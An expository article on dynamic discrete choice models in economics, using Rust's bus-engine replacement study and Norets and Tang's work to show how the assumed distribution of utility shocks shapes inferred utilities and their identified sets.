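# Inferring utilities from dynamic choices when the distribution of utility shocks is unknown

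## Dynamic choice models and the logit assumption

Dynamic discrete choice models describe people or firms who repeatedly pick one option from a short list, where each choice affects the situation they face next. Economists use these models to infer preferences from behaviour. They look for the payoffs under which the recorded actions would have been the best available in the circumstances. Studies of retirement, occupational choice, medical care and the entry of firms into markets use such models.

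The data never include everything the decision-maker knew. Economists therefore attach to each option a random term, called a utility shock, which the decision-maker sees and the researcher does not, and they have to assume something about its distribution. Most applied work uses the type I extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, which leads to the logit formula for choice probabilities. Relying on an assumption about unobserved shocks raises the question of how much of an inferred utility comes from the behaviour and how much from the assumed distribution.

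### The bus-engine problem

The standard example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine and do ordinary maintenance or replace it with a rebuilt one. A replacement cost about $9,500 on the newer buses. An old engine cost more to run and was more likely to fail on the road, which meant towing, repairs and annoyed passengers.

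Zurcher gave Rust the maintenance records of 162 buses between December 1974 and May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust had no data on monthly operating costs or on breakdowns, and passengers' goodwill has no market price. He therefore tried to infer the cost of running an old engine from the mileage at which Zurcher chose to replace it.

Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. If mileage were all that mattered to him, his best policy would have been a cut-off rule under which he replaced every engine once it reached a fixed mileage. Adding a random error to that rule could account for the spread, but Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the researcher would first assume that Zurcher optimizes and then assume that he randomly departs from the optimum. Rust instead treated the random term as information that Zurcher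 takes into account but the odometer does not record. For example, Zurcher might know that a component has just failed, that a driver reports the bus running smoothly, or that every service bay in the shop is full.

### The model in symbols

The observed state, x, is what the researcher can see of the circumstances at the time of a choice. Here x is the mileage since the last engine replacement, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The action, a, is 0 for keeping the engine and 1 for replacing it.

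The per-period utility u(a, x) is the systematic payoff of an action in an observed state, before any shock. For Zurcher it is a cost with a minus sign:

u(0, x) = −c(x)

u(1, x) = −RC − c(0)

where c(x) is the monthly operating cost at mileage x and RC is the cost of a replacement. Each action also carries its own utility shock, ε(0) or ε(1).

The transition probability G(x′ | x, a) is the chance of observing state x′ next month, given this month's state x and action a. The researcher can estimate these probabilities directly from the odometer readings. For the three newest groups of buses, Rust found that an engine in service stays in its mileage interval with probability 0.30, moves up one interval with probability 0.69 and moves up two with probability 0.01. After a replacement, the mileage count restarts from zero. The model assumes that Zurcher knows these probabilities too.

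The discount factor β is the weight on next month's payoff relative to this month's. A manager with β = 0 is myopic and replaces an engine only when doing so gives the higher payoff this month. Rust sets β at 0.9999 in his main estimates.

Let V(x, ε) be the most that Zurcher can expect to get, from now on, when the mileage is x and the current shocks are ε. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x, ε) = max over a of { u(a, x) + ε(a) + β E[ V(x′, ε′) | x, ε, a ] }

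The value of a situation is the value of the better action in it. The value of an action is its payoff today, including the shock, plus the discounted value that Zurcher expects from next month on if he takes it. This discounted value, called the continuation value, is why a manager may replace an engine that is still cheap enough to run this month.

### The maintained assumptions

The equation is too general to estimate as it stands, so economists in this literature make three assumptions about the shocks before introducing the Gumbel distribution.

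Each action has one shock, which has mean zero and is added to u(a, x). Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, use a model of retirement to show what additivity excludes. In that model, unobserved characteristics of a worker may affect how attractive leisure is, but they cannot change how much the worker values an extra dollar of consumption.

The model assumes that shocks are independent over time given the observed state. Once we know next month's mileage, this month's shocks do not help to predict next month's shocks. Rust's version of the assumption, conditional independence, also requires that this month's shocks have no direct effect on next month's mileage. A full service bay is consistent with this, since it will probably be free again soon. A slow leak that Zurcher knows about and the researcher does not would violate it. Rust called the assumption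 strong and tested it by checking whether last month's decision helps to predict this month's. He found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses (a significance level of 0.15), but the test rejected it for the three newest groups (0.004). He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses had caused the rejection.

Shocks are independent of the observed state, so their distribution is the same at every mileage. Rust's general theory lets the distribution vary with x, but he imposed independence when he estimated the bus model. Independence could fail if an old engine can go wrong in more ways than a new one, since the shocks to the cost of keeping it might then vary more.

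With these assumptions in place, the shocks drop out of the continuation value. Define Q(x) as the value Zurcher expects at mileage x before he learns that month's shocks, and v(a, x) as the systematic lifetime value of an action:

v(a, x) = u(a, x) + β Σ G(x′ | x, a) Q(x′), summing over x′

Q(x) = E[ max over a of { v(a, x) + ε(a) } ]

The researcher now has to find 90 numbers, one value of Q for each mileage interval, instead of an unknown function of mileage and two continuous shocks.

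Zurcher replaces the engine when v(1, x) + ε(1) is at least v(0, x) + ε(0), or equivalently when ε(0) − ε(1) is no larger than v(1, x) − v(0, x). Let F be the distribution function of the difference ε(0) − ε(1), and write v₁ and v₀ for the two lifetime values at a given mileage. The choice probability p, meaning the probability of action 1 given the observed state, is then

p = F(v₁ − v₀)

Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, use the same sign convention. F is the distribution of the shock of action 0 minus the shock of action 1, so p rises with v₁. With two actions, only this difference affects the decision, so F is all one needs to know about the shocks. They also assume that F has a positive density everywhere on the real line, so every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and corresponds to exactly one value of v₁ − v₀.

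### The logit assumption and its two formulas

None of this fixes the shape of F. The logit assumption does. It makes the shocks ε(a) independent draws, across actions as well as over time, from the Gumbel distribution. In the version with mean zero, the probability that a shock falls below z is

exp{ −exp[ −(z + γ) ] }

where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant. The density has a single peak and a longer tail on the right than on the left, and its variance is π²/6.

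The attraction of this distribution lies in what happens when one takes a maximum. The probability that every v(a, x) + ε(a) falls below z is the product of the separate probabilities. Multiplying them adds up the inner exponentials, and the result is

exp{ −exp[ −(z + γ − log Σ exp v(a, x)) ] }

with the sum running over actions. This is the original Gumbel distribution again, moved to the right by the logarithm of the sum. Since the original has mean zero, the expected maximum is the size of the move:

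Q(x) = log Σ exp v(a, x)

Economists call this the log-sum formula. The probability that a particular action attains the maximum has an equally short form, the logit choice probability:

Pr(a | x) = exp v(a, x) / Σ exp v(j, x), summing over all actions j

With two actions it reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(v₁ − v₀)]), so F is the logistic distribution. (Researchers who train AI systems to learn goals from human behaviour use the same exponential form under the name Boltzmann rationality.)

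Suppose that at some mileage keeping the engine has a lifetime value of 0 and replacing it has a value of −4. The logit formula gives a replacement probability of 1.8%. The log-sum formula gives an expected value of about 0.018, slightly more than the 0 Zurcher would get by always keeping the engine, because he can replace it in the few months when the shocks make replacement better. If both actions had a value of 0, the expected value would be log 2, or about 0.69. The assumed shock distribution therefore determines both how values translate into choice probabilities and how much it is worth to have a choice later.

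The units in this example are arbitrary. Multiplying all utilities and all shocks by the same positive number would change none of Zurcher's decisions, so the researcher needs a scale normalization, a convention that fixes the unit of utility. Under the logit assumption the convention is usually the variance of π²/6. Rust's estimate of the replacement cost for the newer buses was 11.73 such units. He set this against the actual cost of $9,499, which makes a unit worth about $810, and concluded that Zurcher saw monthly maintenance costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles. At that exchange rate, one standard deviation of a single utility shock is worth about $1,040, which is large beside the systematic costs. (A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found discrepancies in how Rust's data had been processed; correcting them changes the estimates modestly.)

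### Why economists adopted it

The documented reasons for the logit assumption are computational. Rust's estimation method has two loops. The inner loop solves for Q at a trial set of cost parameters, and the outer loop adjusts the parameters to improve the fit, after which the inner loop has to run again. On an IBM PC, solving for the 90 values took about a minute, and evaluating the fit once on the full data took about four. Without the two closed forms, the method would also have needed a numerical integral over the shocks at every mileage in every round, which would have added to the computing time.

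Much of the simplification, however, comes from conditional independence. Rust's main theorem holds for a whole class of shock distributions, and he uses the extreme-value (Gumbel) case as an example to make the formulas concrete. He tested conditional independence and checked whether his results changed with the form of the cost function and the width of the mileage intervals, but he reported no similar check on the Gumbel shape.

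Later authors give much the same account. Aguirregabiria and Mira attribute the more extensive development of Rust's framework to its relative simplicity and its likeness to the familiar static logit model. Norets and Shimizu (2023) write in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the computational burden is "considerably alleviated" under Gumbel shocks, and that this is why the dynamic logit predominates in applications. Simplicity, familiarity and easier computation are good reasons to use the logit formula, but they are not evidence that the shocks in the Madison bus garage followed a Gumbel distribution.

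With more than two actions, the assumption is more demanding because it also makes the shocks independent across actions. Aguirregabiria and Mira give the example of a young man choosing between white-collar and blue-collar work. An illness that the researcher cannot observe would probably lower his earnings in both. Models that allow for such correlation no longer have the closed forms, so the researcher has to simulate the integrals.

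### Identification and counterfactuals

Suppose the Madison records went on forever. The researcher would then know the exact replacement probability at each of the 90 mileages, along with all the transition probabilities. A utility is point identified if only one value is consistent with this unlimited data and the assumptions. If several values are consistent with them, those values form the identified set. Observing more buses reduces sampling error but does not shrink the identified set.

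Even if a researcher knows F and β, the utilities are not point-identified without further assumptions. At 90 mileages there are 180 per-period utilities, one for keeping and one for replacing at each mileage, and Norets and Tang show that the model supplies only 90 equations for them. Rust had a similar problem with the discount factor. When he required operating costs to rise linearly with mileage, β = 0.9999 fitted the data on the newer buses better than β = 0 (log-likelihoods of −132.4 and −134.7). When he let costs take any value at each mileage, both discount factors fitted equally well, at −110.8. His evidence that Zurcher was patient therefore depended on the assumed shape of the cost function.

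Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, list the conditions that together deliver a single answer for one decision-maker, and report that most applications rely on them:

- the researcher observes every state variable except the shocks;
- the shocks are additive;
- the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks;
- conditional independence holds;
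- the payoff of one action is zero, or some other known number, in every state;
- the researcher knows the discount factor.

The logit assumption specifies the distribution of utility shocks. Norets and Tang prove that without a known distribution, the utilities are only set identified, even if the researcher keeps a restriction such as linear costs.

A bus company or a government usually needs utilities to compute a counterfactual, a prediction of behaviour or welfare after a change in payoffs or transition probabilities. In Norets and Tang's job search example, a higher unemployment benefit changes payoffs and a longer entitlement period changes transition probabilities. In either case, the researcher changes the model, solves the Bellman equation again and computes the new choice probabilities. A counterfactual can be point identified or have its own identified set.

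Rust's counterfactual was a demand curve for engines. He varied the price of parts in the fitted model for the 1975 buses and computed the expected number of replacements a year at each price. Actual prices had barely moved, so a simple regression of replacements on prices could not have produced the curve. He drew it for both β = 0.9999 and β = 0, the myopic case. The two curves meet at the actual price of $4,343, and the myopic curve predicts more replacements below that price and fewer above it.

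## What the shock distribution contributes to an inferred utility

At a mileage where Zurcher replaces the engine 1.8% of the time, the logit formula implies that the lifetime value of replacing it is 4 units lower than that of keeping it, as in the earlier example. A researcher who assumed the difference between the two shocks was normal, with the same variance, would infer a gap of 3.8 units. With a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the gap would be 4.3 units.

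The three researchers would disagree proportionally more about the value of having a choice. The option to replace the engine when the shocks favour it is worth 0.018 units under the logit assumption, 0.012 with normal shocks and 0.023 with Laplace shocks.

F therefore enters an inferred utility twice. The researcher uses its quantiles to convert choice probabilities into differences in lifetime value. Its tails determine how much the decision-maker expects to gain from choosing again later. Every lifetime value includes that expected gain, so the researcher has to subtract it to get a per-period utility.

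### From choice probabilities to payoffs

In their Lemma 1, Norets and Tang derive an equation that shows both effects. It contains only payoffs, transition probabilities, the discount factor, choice probabilities and two features of F, with no continuation values.

Write ε for the shock difference ε(0) − ε(1), and recall that Q is the expected value of the larger of v₁ + ε(1) and v₀ + ε(0). Take action 1 as the benchmark and move its payoff outside the maximum. Since the shocks have mean zero, this gives

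Q = v₁ + E[ max{0, ε − (v₁ − v₀)} ]

With action 0 as the benchmark, the same step gives

Q = v₀ + E[ max{0, (v₁ − v₀) − ε} ]

In both lines, the expectation is the value of being free to abandon the benchmark action when the shocks favour the other one.

To get v₁ − v₀ from the data, the researcher inverts p = F(v₁ − v₀):

v₁ − v₀ = F⁻¹(p)

Call this quantile δ. It is also the decision-maker's cut-off, since he takes action 1 whenever ε is at or below δ.

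To work out the two expectations, define

e = ∫ s dF(s), with s running from δ to infinity

This is the part of the mean of ε that comes from values above the cut-off. Dividing it by 1 − p would give the average shock difference in the periods when the decision-maker takes action 0. For short, call e itself the truncated mean. Then

E[ max{0, ε − δ} ] = e − (1 − p)δ

E[ max{0, δ − ε} ] = e + pδ

The second line follows because ε has mean zero, so the values below the cut-off contribute −e.

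Now return to the definition of a lifetime value as today's payoff plus β times the expected Q. Suppose there are K observed states. Let u₁, u₀, v₁, v₀, p, δ and e each stand for a column of K numbers, one per state, and let G₁ and G₀ be the K-by-K matrices of transition probabilities under the two actions. Products such as pδ are state by state. Substituting for Q gives

v₁ = u₁ + βG₁[ v₁ + e − (1 − p)δ ]

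v₀ = u₀ + βG₀[ v₀ + e + pδ ]

Each equation now contains only one of the two lifetime values, so one can solve them separately. Subtracting the solution for v₀ from the solution for v₁, and remembering that the difference is δ, yields Lemma 1:

δ = (I − βG₁)⁻¹{ u₁ + βG₁[ e − (1 − p)δ ] } − (I − βG₀)⁻¹{ u₀ + βG₀[ e + pδ ] }

The matrix (I − βG₁)⁻¹ equals the series I + βG₁ + β²G₁² + …, which sums discounted payoffs over all periods for someone who always takes action 1. The first half of the right-hand side is therefore the value of always taking action 1 plus the value of all later opportunities to do something else. The second half is the same sum for action 0.

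The converse of the lemma also holds: any list of probabilities p that satisfies the equation is the behaviour that the model predicts. To show this, Norets and Tang take the two halves of the right-hand side as candidate lifetime values and reverse the steps of the proof. The candidates solve the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so p must be the predicted behaviour. The lemma's equation therefore contains every restriction the model places on choice probabilities.

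F appears in it only through δ and e. With 90 mileages that makes at most 180 numbers, and any two shock distributions that agree on them imply the same utilities. The two columns are not equally close to the data, however. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2018), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, write the truncated mean as an integral of quantiles. In the present notation,

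e = ∫ F⁻¹(t) dt, with t running from p to 1

So δ depends on F at one point, while e depends on the whole tail beyond that point, including parts that don't correspond to any choice probability in the data.

The logit assumption makes the shock distribution's contribution easy to overlook. With a logistic F, δ is log p − log(1 − p), and the two expectations simplify to −log p and −log(1 − p). *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) gives the version for any number of actions, in which the expected value of a situation exceeds the lifetime value of an action by γ − log p, where p is the probability of that action. (Euler's constant γ appears because the Gumbel shocks there have mean γ instead of zero.) A researcher can therefore get both the value difference and the value of later choice from an observed frequency by taking logarithms, without examining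 the tails of the shock distribution.

If β = 0, every term with e in it disappears, and Lemma 1 reduces to

F⁻¹(p) = u₁ − u₀

A myopic manager (β = 0) places no value on choosing again, so only the quantiles of F matter. Buchholz and colleagues argue that in this static case a flexible utility function can make up for a wrong shock distribution and still match any pattern of choices. In a dynamic model, they point out, the shock distribution is also part of what the decision-maker believes about the future, so getting it wrong is no longer harmless. But their static argument concerns only fit, and even with β = 0 the utility difference that fits the choices changes with the quantiles of F.

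### A firm that may leave its market

An example with a single state shows how much the tails of the shock distribution can affect the inferred utility. Each period, a firm either stays in a market and receives u plus a shock, or leaves and receives only a shock that period and 0 in every later period. The discount factor is 0.95, and in records of many identical firms, 10% of those still in the market leave each period. The task is to infer u from this exit rate.

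Let staying be action 1, so that p = 0.9. Nothing happens after the firm leaves, so v₀ = 0 and the lifetime value of staying is simply δ. The equation for v₁ becomes

δ = u + β[ δ + e − (1 − p)δ ]

and solving for u gives

u = (1 − βp)δ − βe = 0.145δ − 0.95e

We still need to find δ and e. The logistic distribution has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. For the comparison, we give the other two shapes the same variance.

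With logistic shocks, δ = log(0.9/0.1) = log 9 = 2.197. The truncated mean is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) = 0.325, so u = 0.3186 − 0.3088 = +0.010.

With normal shocks, the standard deviation is π/√3 = 1.814. The 90% quantile of the standard normal is 1.2816, so δ = 1.814 × 1.2816 = 2.324. The truncated mean is the standard deviation times the standard normal density at 1.2816, which is 1.814 × 0.1755 = 0.318. So u = 0.3370 − 0.3024 = +0.035.

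The Laplace distribution has density exp(−|s|/b)/(2b) and variance 2b², so b = π/√6 = 1.283. The chance of a value above δ is ½ exp(−δ/b). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives δ = b log 5 = 2.064. Values above a positive cut-off exceed it by b on average, so e = 0.1 × (2.064 + 1.283) = 0.335. This gives u = 0.2993 − 0.3179 = −0.019.

| Shock difference | Quantile δ | Truncated mean e | Value of being free to leave, e − 0.1δ | Inferred u |
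|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.197 | 0.325 | 0.105 | +0.010 |
| Normal | 2.324 | 0.318 | 0.086 | +0.035 |
| Laplace | 2.064 | 0.335 | 0.128 | −0.019 |

Given the same exit rate, two researchers would tell a regulator that the firm covers its running costs, and the third would say it does not.

The reason is easier to see if we write the formula as

u = 0.05δ − 0.95(e − 0.1δ)

The first term spreads the lifetime advantage of staying evenly over all future periods. The second subtracts the part that comes from being free to leave next period. In the logistic case, the advantage of staying is worth 2.20 units, of which 2.00 comes from the chance to leave later, when the shocks make leaving attractive. The remaining 0.20 is the value of earning u forever. Fatter tails make very attractive chances to leave more likely. With Laplace shocks, the prospect of leaving later is worth more than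 the whole advantage of staying, so the firm must be losing money on average while it waits.

The disagreement about the sign comes from the tail beyond the cut-off, not from the differences in δ between the rows. If we rescale the normal and Laplace distributions so that their 90% quantiles equal the logistic value of 2.197, the inferred payoffs are +0.033 and −0.020, which still have opposite signs. If β were 0, the payoff would equal δ, which is positive in all three rows and at most 13% higher in one than in another. Any symmetric shock distribution would then give a positive payoff, because the firm stays more than half the time.

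The example is close to the point where the inferred payoff changes sign. The payoff falls to zero at a discount factor β of 0.942 with Laplace shocks, 0.954 with logistic shocks and 0.964 with normal shocks. At β = 0.90 all three payoffs are positive (0.091, 0.125 and 0.155), and at β = 0.99 all three are negative (−0.106, −0.082 and −0.062). The shape of F therefore affects the sign only when β is between 0.942 and 0.964. In this example, switching from logistic to normal shocks raises u by 0.025, about as much as raising β from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers it (0.023).

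### The unit of utility

Doubling u, δ and e everywhere in Lemma 1 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so we need to normalize the scale here too. If everyone agrees on the shape of F, the choice of unit is harmless. Comparing different shapes is harder, because a normal and a Laplace distribution can have the same scale in more than one sense.

The table equates variances. Equating the 90% quantiles instead gave slightly different numbers. Norets and Tang use a third convention, which sets the truncated mean at the median of F to log 2, its value for the logistic distribution. They chose it because it keeps the conditions that a computer has to check linear in the unknowns. In the exit example it gives +0.033 for normal shocks and −0.020 for Laplace shocks, which match the equal-quantile numbers to three decimals.

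The normal payoff in the table is three and a half times the logistic one, but this ratio has little significance because it changes with the convention. The convention does not affect the sign of a payoff or the ratio of two payoffs inferred under the same F. Rust relied on such a ratio when he used the known price of a replacement to convert his estimates into dollars. The conversion removes the arbitrary unit, but the dollar figure for maintenance still depends on the assumed shape of F, because the shape affects the ratio.

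Researchers can normalize scale without loss of generality only if they have left the scale of the payoffs open. Norets and Tang require that multiplying any permitted list of payoffs by a positive number gives another permitted list. The assumption that operating costs rise with mileage meets this requirement, but the assumption that a replacement costs 10 units does not, because it fixes the unit. A researcher who fixes a payoff this way has to treat the spread of the shocks as another unknown.

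### Whether choices can reveal the shock distribution

The data cannot determine the shape of the shock distribution F when payoffs are unrestricted. Lemma 1 gives K equations for the 2K numbers in u₁ and u₀. For any F with mean zero and a positive density, δ and e can be computed from the observed choice probabilities. Then, for any u₀, the equation gives a u₁ that reproduces those probabilities exactly.

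Setting u₀ to zero in every state does not change this, because K equations remain for K unknowns and a solution always exists. Different distributions therefore all fit perfectly, and comparing their fit cannot show which is correct. In the exit example, all three shapes imply an exit rate of exactly 10%, so records of another million firms would not distinguish them.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows exactly what the researcher must assume to infer utilities from two periods of data with any number of actions. Once the researcher fixes the shock distribution, the discount factor and the payoffs of one reference action (its utility now and its lifetime value next period), exactly one list of utilities for the other actions fits the data. If the researcher fixes any of these differently, another list fits equally well. Someone who knows only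 F and β can still recover the difference in value between taking some action now followed by the reference action next period and taking the reference action both times, with the best available choices afterwards in either case. This equals the difference in utilities only if the decision-maker is myopic. Knowing that one action is final, as leaving is in the exit example, does not help by itself. The useful assumption in that example is that leaving has a payoff of 0. If leaving gave a single payoff of 1 unit, the inferred u under logistic shocks would be 0.060 instead of 0.010, a larger change than either alternative shape of the shock distribution produces.

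*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* also counts the discount factor, β, as an unknown. With J observed states, the model needs J + 1 more restrictions to identify the payoffs and β, even when the researcher assumes Gumbel shocks. For Zurcher's 90 mileages, that is 91 restrictions. Fixing the payoff of one action at each mileage would supply 90 of them, and fixing β would supply the other.

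If the researcher restricts how payoffs vary from state to state, some choices of F may no longer fit the data. In Norets and Tang's version of the bus model, replacing an engine has a payoff of zero, and the payoff of keeping it is a linear function of its mileage. The 90 equations then have only two unknowns, an intercept and a slope. For a given F, usually no intercept and slope solve all the equations, and in that case the data are inconsistent with the combination of F and the linear function.

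Extending the exit example shows how such a test works. Suppose firms are small, medium or large and never change size, and the payoff of staying rises by the same amount from small to medium as from medium to large. Each period 30% of small firms and 2% of large firms leave, and β is again 0.95. Under logistic shocks, these exit rates imply payoffs of −0.296 for small firms and +0.175 for large ones. The payoff for medium firms must then be the average, −0.061, which implies an exit rate of 14.5%. The implied rate is 15.9% with normal shocks and 13.2% with Laplace shocks. The true exit rate of medium firms can match at most one of these figures, so it rules out at least two of the three shapes.

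That test is valid but weak. Telling 14.5% from 15.9% with reasonable confidence would take more than 2,500 observations of medium firms, even if the other two exit rates were known exactly. A larger problem is that a poor fit may be due to the linear payoff function. Suppose the shocks are in fact normal and medium firms leave at a rate of 14.5%. The equations balance again if the payoff of medium firms lies 0.02 units above the straight line, on a scale that runs from −0.28 for small firms to +0.17 for large ones. An economist is unlikely to know a profit function that precisely. Rust's evidence on the discount factor depended on linear costs in the same way.

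In *A test of the extreme value type I assumption*, Larsen, Oswald and colleagues (2012) examined whether the shocks in the bus-engine model are Gumbel, using flexible distributions that do not impose that shape. In most specifications they could not reject Gumbel shocks. They also report that flexible distributions detect skewness and kurtosis (lopsidedness and heavy tails) that would otherwise go unnoticed. Their failure to reject Gumbel shocks is the best direct evidence that Rust's assumption was reasonable for his data, but it does not establish that the shocks were Gumbel, because other distributions might also have passed the test.

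When the number of observed states is finite, other shock distributions will always fit the same choices. Magnac and Thesmar note that in this case no parametric form for the payoffs can identify the shock distribution F. This is because, by Lemma 1, K states involve F only through K quantiles and K truncated means, and one can change F between those quantiles while keeping all of these values the same. Buchholz and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a state variable that varies continuously, so that the choice probabilities fill an interval.

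Even the limited test with linear payoffs assumes that F is the same in every state. If F can differ across states, the researcher can fit each mileage with its own shock distribution. Norets and Tang considered dropping the assumption but concluded that the remaining restrictions would probably be too weak to be useful in empirical work.

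## The set of utilities compatible with observed choices

The exit example gave three different payoffs for the same firm because it used three shock distributions. The whole identified set contains all the utilities implied by at least one distribution F with mean zero and a positive density. No computer can try every such distribution, but Norets and Tang showed that this is unnecessary. F enters Lemma 1 only through a quantile δ and a truncated mean e for each state, so we only need to know which combinations of quantiles and truncated means such a distribution could produce.

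### Which quantiles and truncated means fit together

Norets and Tang's Lemma 4 gives the answer. Number the K observed states in descending order of choice probability, so that p(1) is the highest and p(K) the lowest, and suppose for now that no two are equal. A shock distribution with mean zero, a positive density, quantiles δ(i) and truncated means e(i) exists if and only if

e(1) / (1 − p(1)) > δ(1)

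δ(i) > [ e(i+1) − e(i) ] / [ p(i) − p(i+1) ] > δ(i+1), for each pair of neighbouring states

δ(K) > −e(K) / p(K)

The middle line compares neighbouring cut-offs. The truncated mean e(i+1) covers all shocks above the lower cut-off, and e(i) covers those above the higher one. Their difference is the part of the mean that comes from shocks between the two. Dividing it by the probability of a shock in that range gives the average shock there, which must lie between the two cut-offs. The first line requires the shocks above the highest cut-off to average more than that cut-off, and the last line requires the shocks below the lowest cut-off to average less than that one.

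Every distribution satisfies these conditions, so it remains to show that they are sufficient. Norets and Tang do this by constructing a density. Beyond the outermost cut-offs, it has exponential tails with the required means. Between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs, it has two flat steps that meet at the required mean, with heights chosen to give the interval the right probability and mean. The lemma only needs one distribution that works, so the density doesn't have to resemble a bell curve.

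### Testing a candidate utility

Lemmas 1 and 4 together give Theorem 1. When the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, a list of utilities is compatible with the observed choice probabilities if and only if some δ and e satisfy both the equation of Lemma 1 and the inequalities of Lemma 4. States with the same choice probability must also have the same δ and e.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, the bounds are sharp. Aguirregabiria and colleagues also call them sharp, and add that Norets and Tang get them without exclusion restrictions, which assume that some observed variable affects one part of the model and not another.

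Corollary 4 uses the theorem to define the identified set. It adds the median of F to the list of quantiles and fixes the unit of utility with the log 2 convention introduced earlier. The identified set contains every permitted list of utilities for which suitable values of δ, e and the median exist.

Once we know the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and β, all of these conditions are linear in the unknowns. Utilities, quantiles and truncated means are added and multiplied by known numbers, but never by each other. Linear programming is the standard method for deciding whether linear equations and inequalities have a solution. To deal with the strict inequalities, Norets and Tang allow each one to fail by up to t and find the smallest possible t. If this t is negative, all the inequalities hold strictly.

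In the bus model with linear costs, the program has 93 unknowns: two cost parameters, 90 truncated means and the median. The equation in Lemma 1 gives the 90 quantiles. Lemma 4 adds 182 inequalities, two for each of the 90 mileages and two for the median. Norets and Tang solved one such program in about one second on an ordinary PC.

The identified set is convex whenever the set of permitted utilities is convex. If two lists of utilities are both compatible with the data, each forms a solution together with its own δ, e and median. The average of the two solutions is also a solution, because the constraints are linear equations and inequalities. This average also corresponds to a shock distribution, whose quantiles are the averages of the original two distributions' quantiles. Fixing the variance of F instead of the truncated mean would invalidate this argument, because averaging the quantiles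 of two distributions with the same variance generally produces a distribution with a smaller variance.

Convexity makes the set easier to compute. The possible values of any single utility form an interval, so the researcher only needs to find its two endpoints. For two cost parameters, the researcher can choose a direction in the plane, find the furthest compatible points in that direction and its opposite, and repeat this for other directions until the set's outline is clear.

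The inequalities also imply that the set is never a single point. Suppose no two states have the same choice probability, and some pair of cost parameters satisfies every condition. Because the inequalities are strict, they still hold after a small change in the parameters, and the quantiles adjust to keep Lemma 1 true. Nearby parameters are therefore also compatible with the data. This holds even for a linear cost function with two unknowns and 90 equations, which would have a single solution if F were known. Buchholz and colleagues conclude more generally that point identification is impossible when the state space is discrete and the shocks are continuously distributed.

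Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to static choice in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*. They bound the probability that people would choose an option from a menu they have never faced. The distribution of preferences is unknown, so they find each bound by solving a linear program over all the distributions that reproduce the observed choices. They warn that replacing a continuous range of preferences with a finite grid can make the bounds too tight. Lemma 4 avoids this problem in the two-action model because it needs no grid of possible shocks.

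### Three choice probabilities worked by hand

Suppose a decision-maker is myopic (β = 0) and chooses action 1 with probability 0.8 in one state, 0.5 in a second and 0.2 in a third. Then the quantile δ in each state equals the utility difference u₁ − u₀ in that state. The logit formula gives log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the first difference, 0 for the second and −1.39 for the third.

Now drop the logit assumption. The second state has a choice probability of exactly one half, so its cut-off is the median of F, and the scale normalization sets e(2) = log 2, or about 0.693. The conditions of Lemma 4 become

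5e(1) > δ(1) > [ log 2 − e(1) ] / 0.3 > δ(2)

δ(2) > [ e(3) − log 2 ] / 0.3 > δ(3) > −5e(3)

Suppose first that the median of F is zero, as it is for any symmetric shock distribution. Then δ(2) = 0, and the first line requires e(1) to be less than log 2. Therefore δ(1) is less than 5 log 2, or about 3.47, and it must also be positive. Every value in between is possible, because we can always choose e(1) just below log 2. The identified set for the first utility difference is therefore (0, 3.47), and by symmetry the set for the third is (−3.47, 0).

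With the median at zero, the two lines no longer share an unknown, so any value from the first interval can be paired with any value from the second. A researcher who assumes logit shocks concludes that the advantage of action 1 in the first state equals its disadvantage in the third. Without that assumption, the ratio of the two could be any positive number.

If we do not fix the median, it can lie anywhere between the average of the lower half of the shocks, −2 log 2, and the average of the upper half, 2 log 2. The first line requires e(1) < log 2 − 0.3δ(2), so a lower median raises the limit on e(1). At the lowest possible median, this limit is 1.6 log 2, and δ(1) can rise almost to 8 log 2, or 5.55. Since δ(1) must exceed the median, it can fall almost to −2 log 2, or −1.39. The identified set for δ(1) is (−1.39, 5.55).

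The set includes negative numbers, although the decision-maker picks action 1 four times out of five. Suppose, for example, that 80% of the shock differences are close to −1.39 and the other 20% are close to 5.55. Their mean is zero, and their truncated mean at the median is log 2, as required. Since ε is the shock of action 0 minus the shock of action 1, a negative value favours action 1. In 80% of periods, the shocks therefore favour action 1 by about 1.39, which can outweigh a utility difference of −1.38. In the other 20%, they favour action 0 by about 5.55.

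The same distribution produces the upper end of the set. Hardly any shocks fall between the two clusters, so moving the utility difference from −1.38 to 5.54 would barely change the choice probability. Simple distributions are also enough in the static problem of Scheid and colleagues, where any compatible value can be reached with at most r + 2 preference types, given r observed restrictions.

The numbers depend on the scale normalization, as in the exit example. If we instead give every F the variance of the logistic distribution, the set for the first utility difference is (−0.91, 3.63). The sign of this difference is uncertain under either normalization. The utility difference is also largest in the first state and smallest in the third under both, because all three states share one F and a higher choice probability requires a higher cut-off.

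### The firm that may leave its market

The same method gives the full set of payoffs for the firm in the earlier exit example, which stays in its market with probability 0.9 and has a discount factor of 0.95. Its payoff from staying is

u = 0.145δ − 0.95e

where δ is the 90% quantile of F. Lemma 4 connects this quantile to the median, which we write δₘ:

10e > δ > [ log 2 − e ] / 0.4 > δₘ > −2 log 2

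The identified set for u is (−1.39, 0.62). The payoffs found earlier for the three familiar shapes occupy a tiny part of it. If we fix the median at zero, the set shrinks to (−0.66, 0.35), which still includes both negative and positive values.

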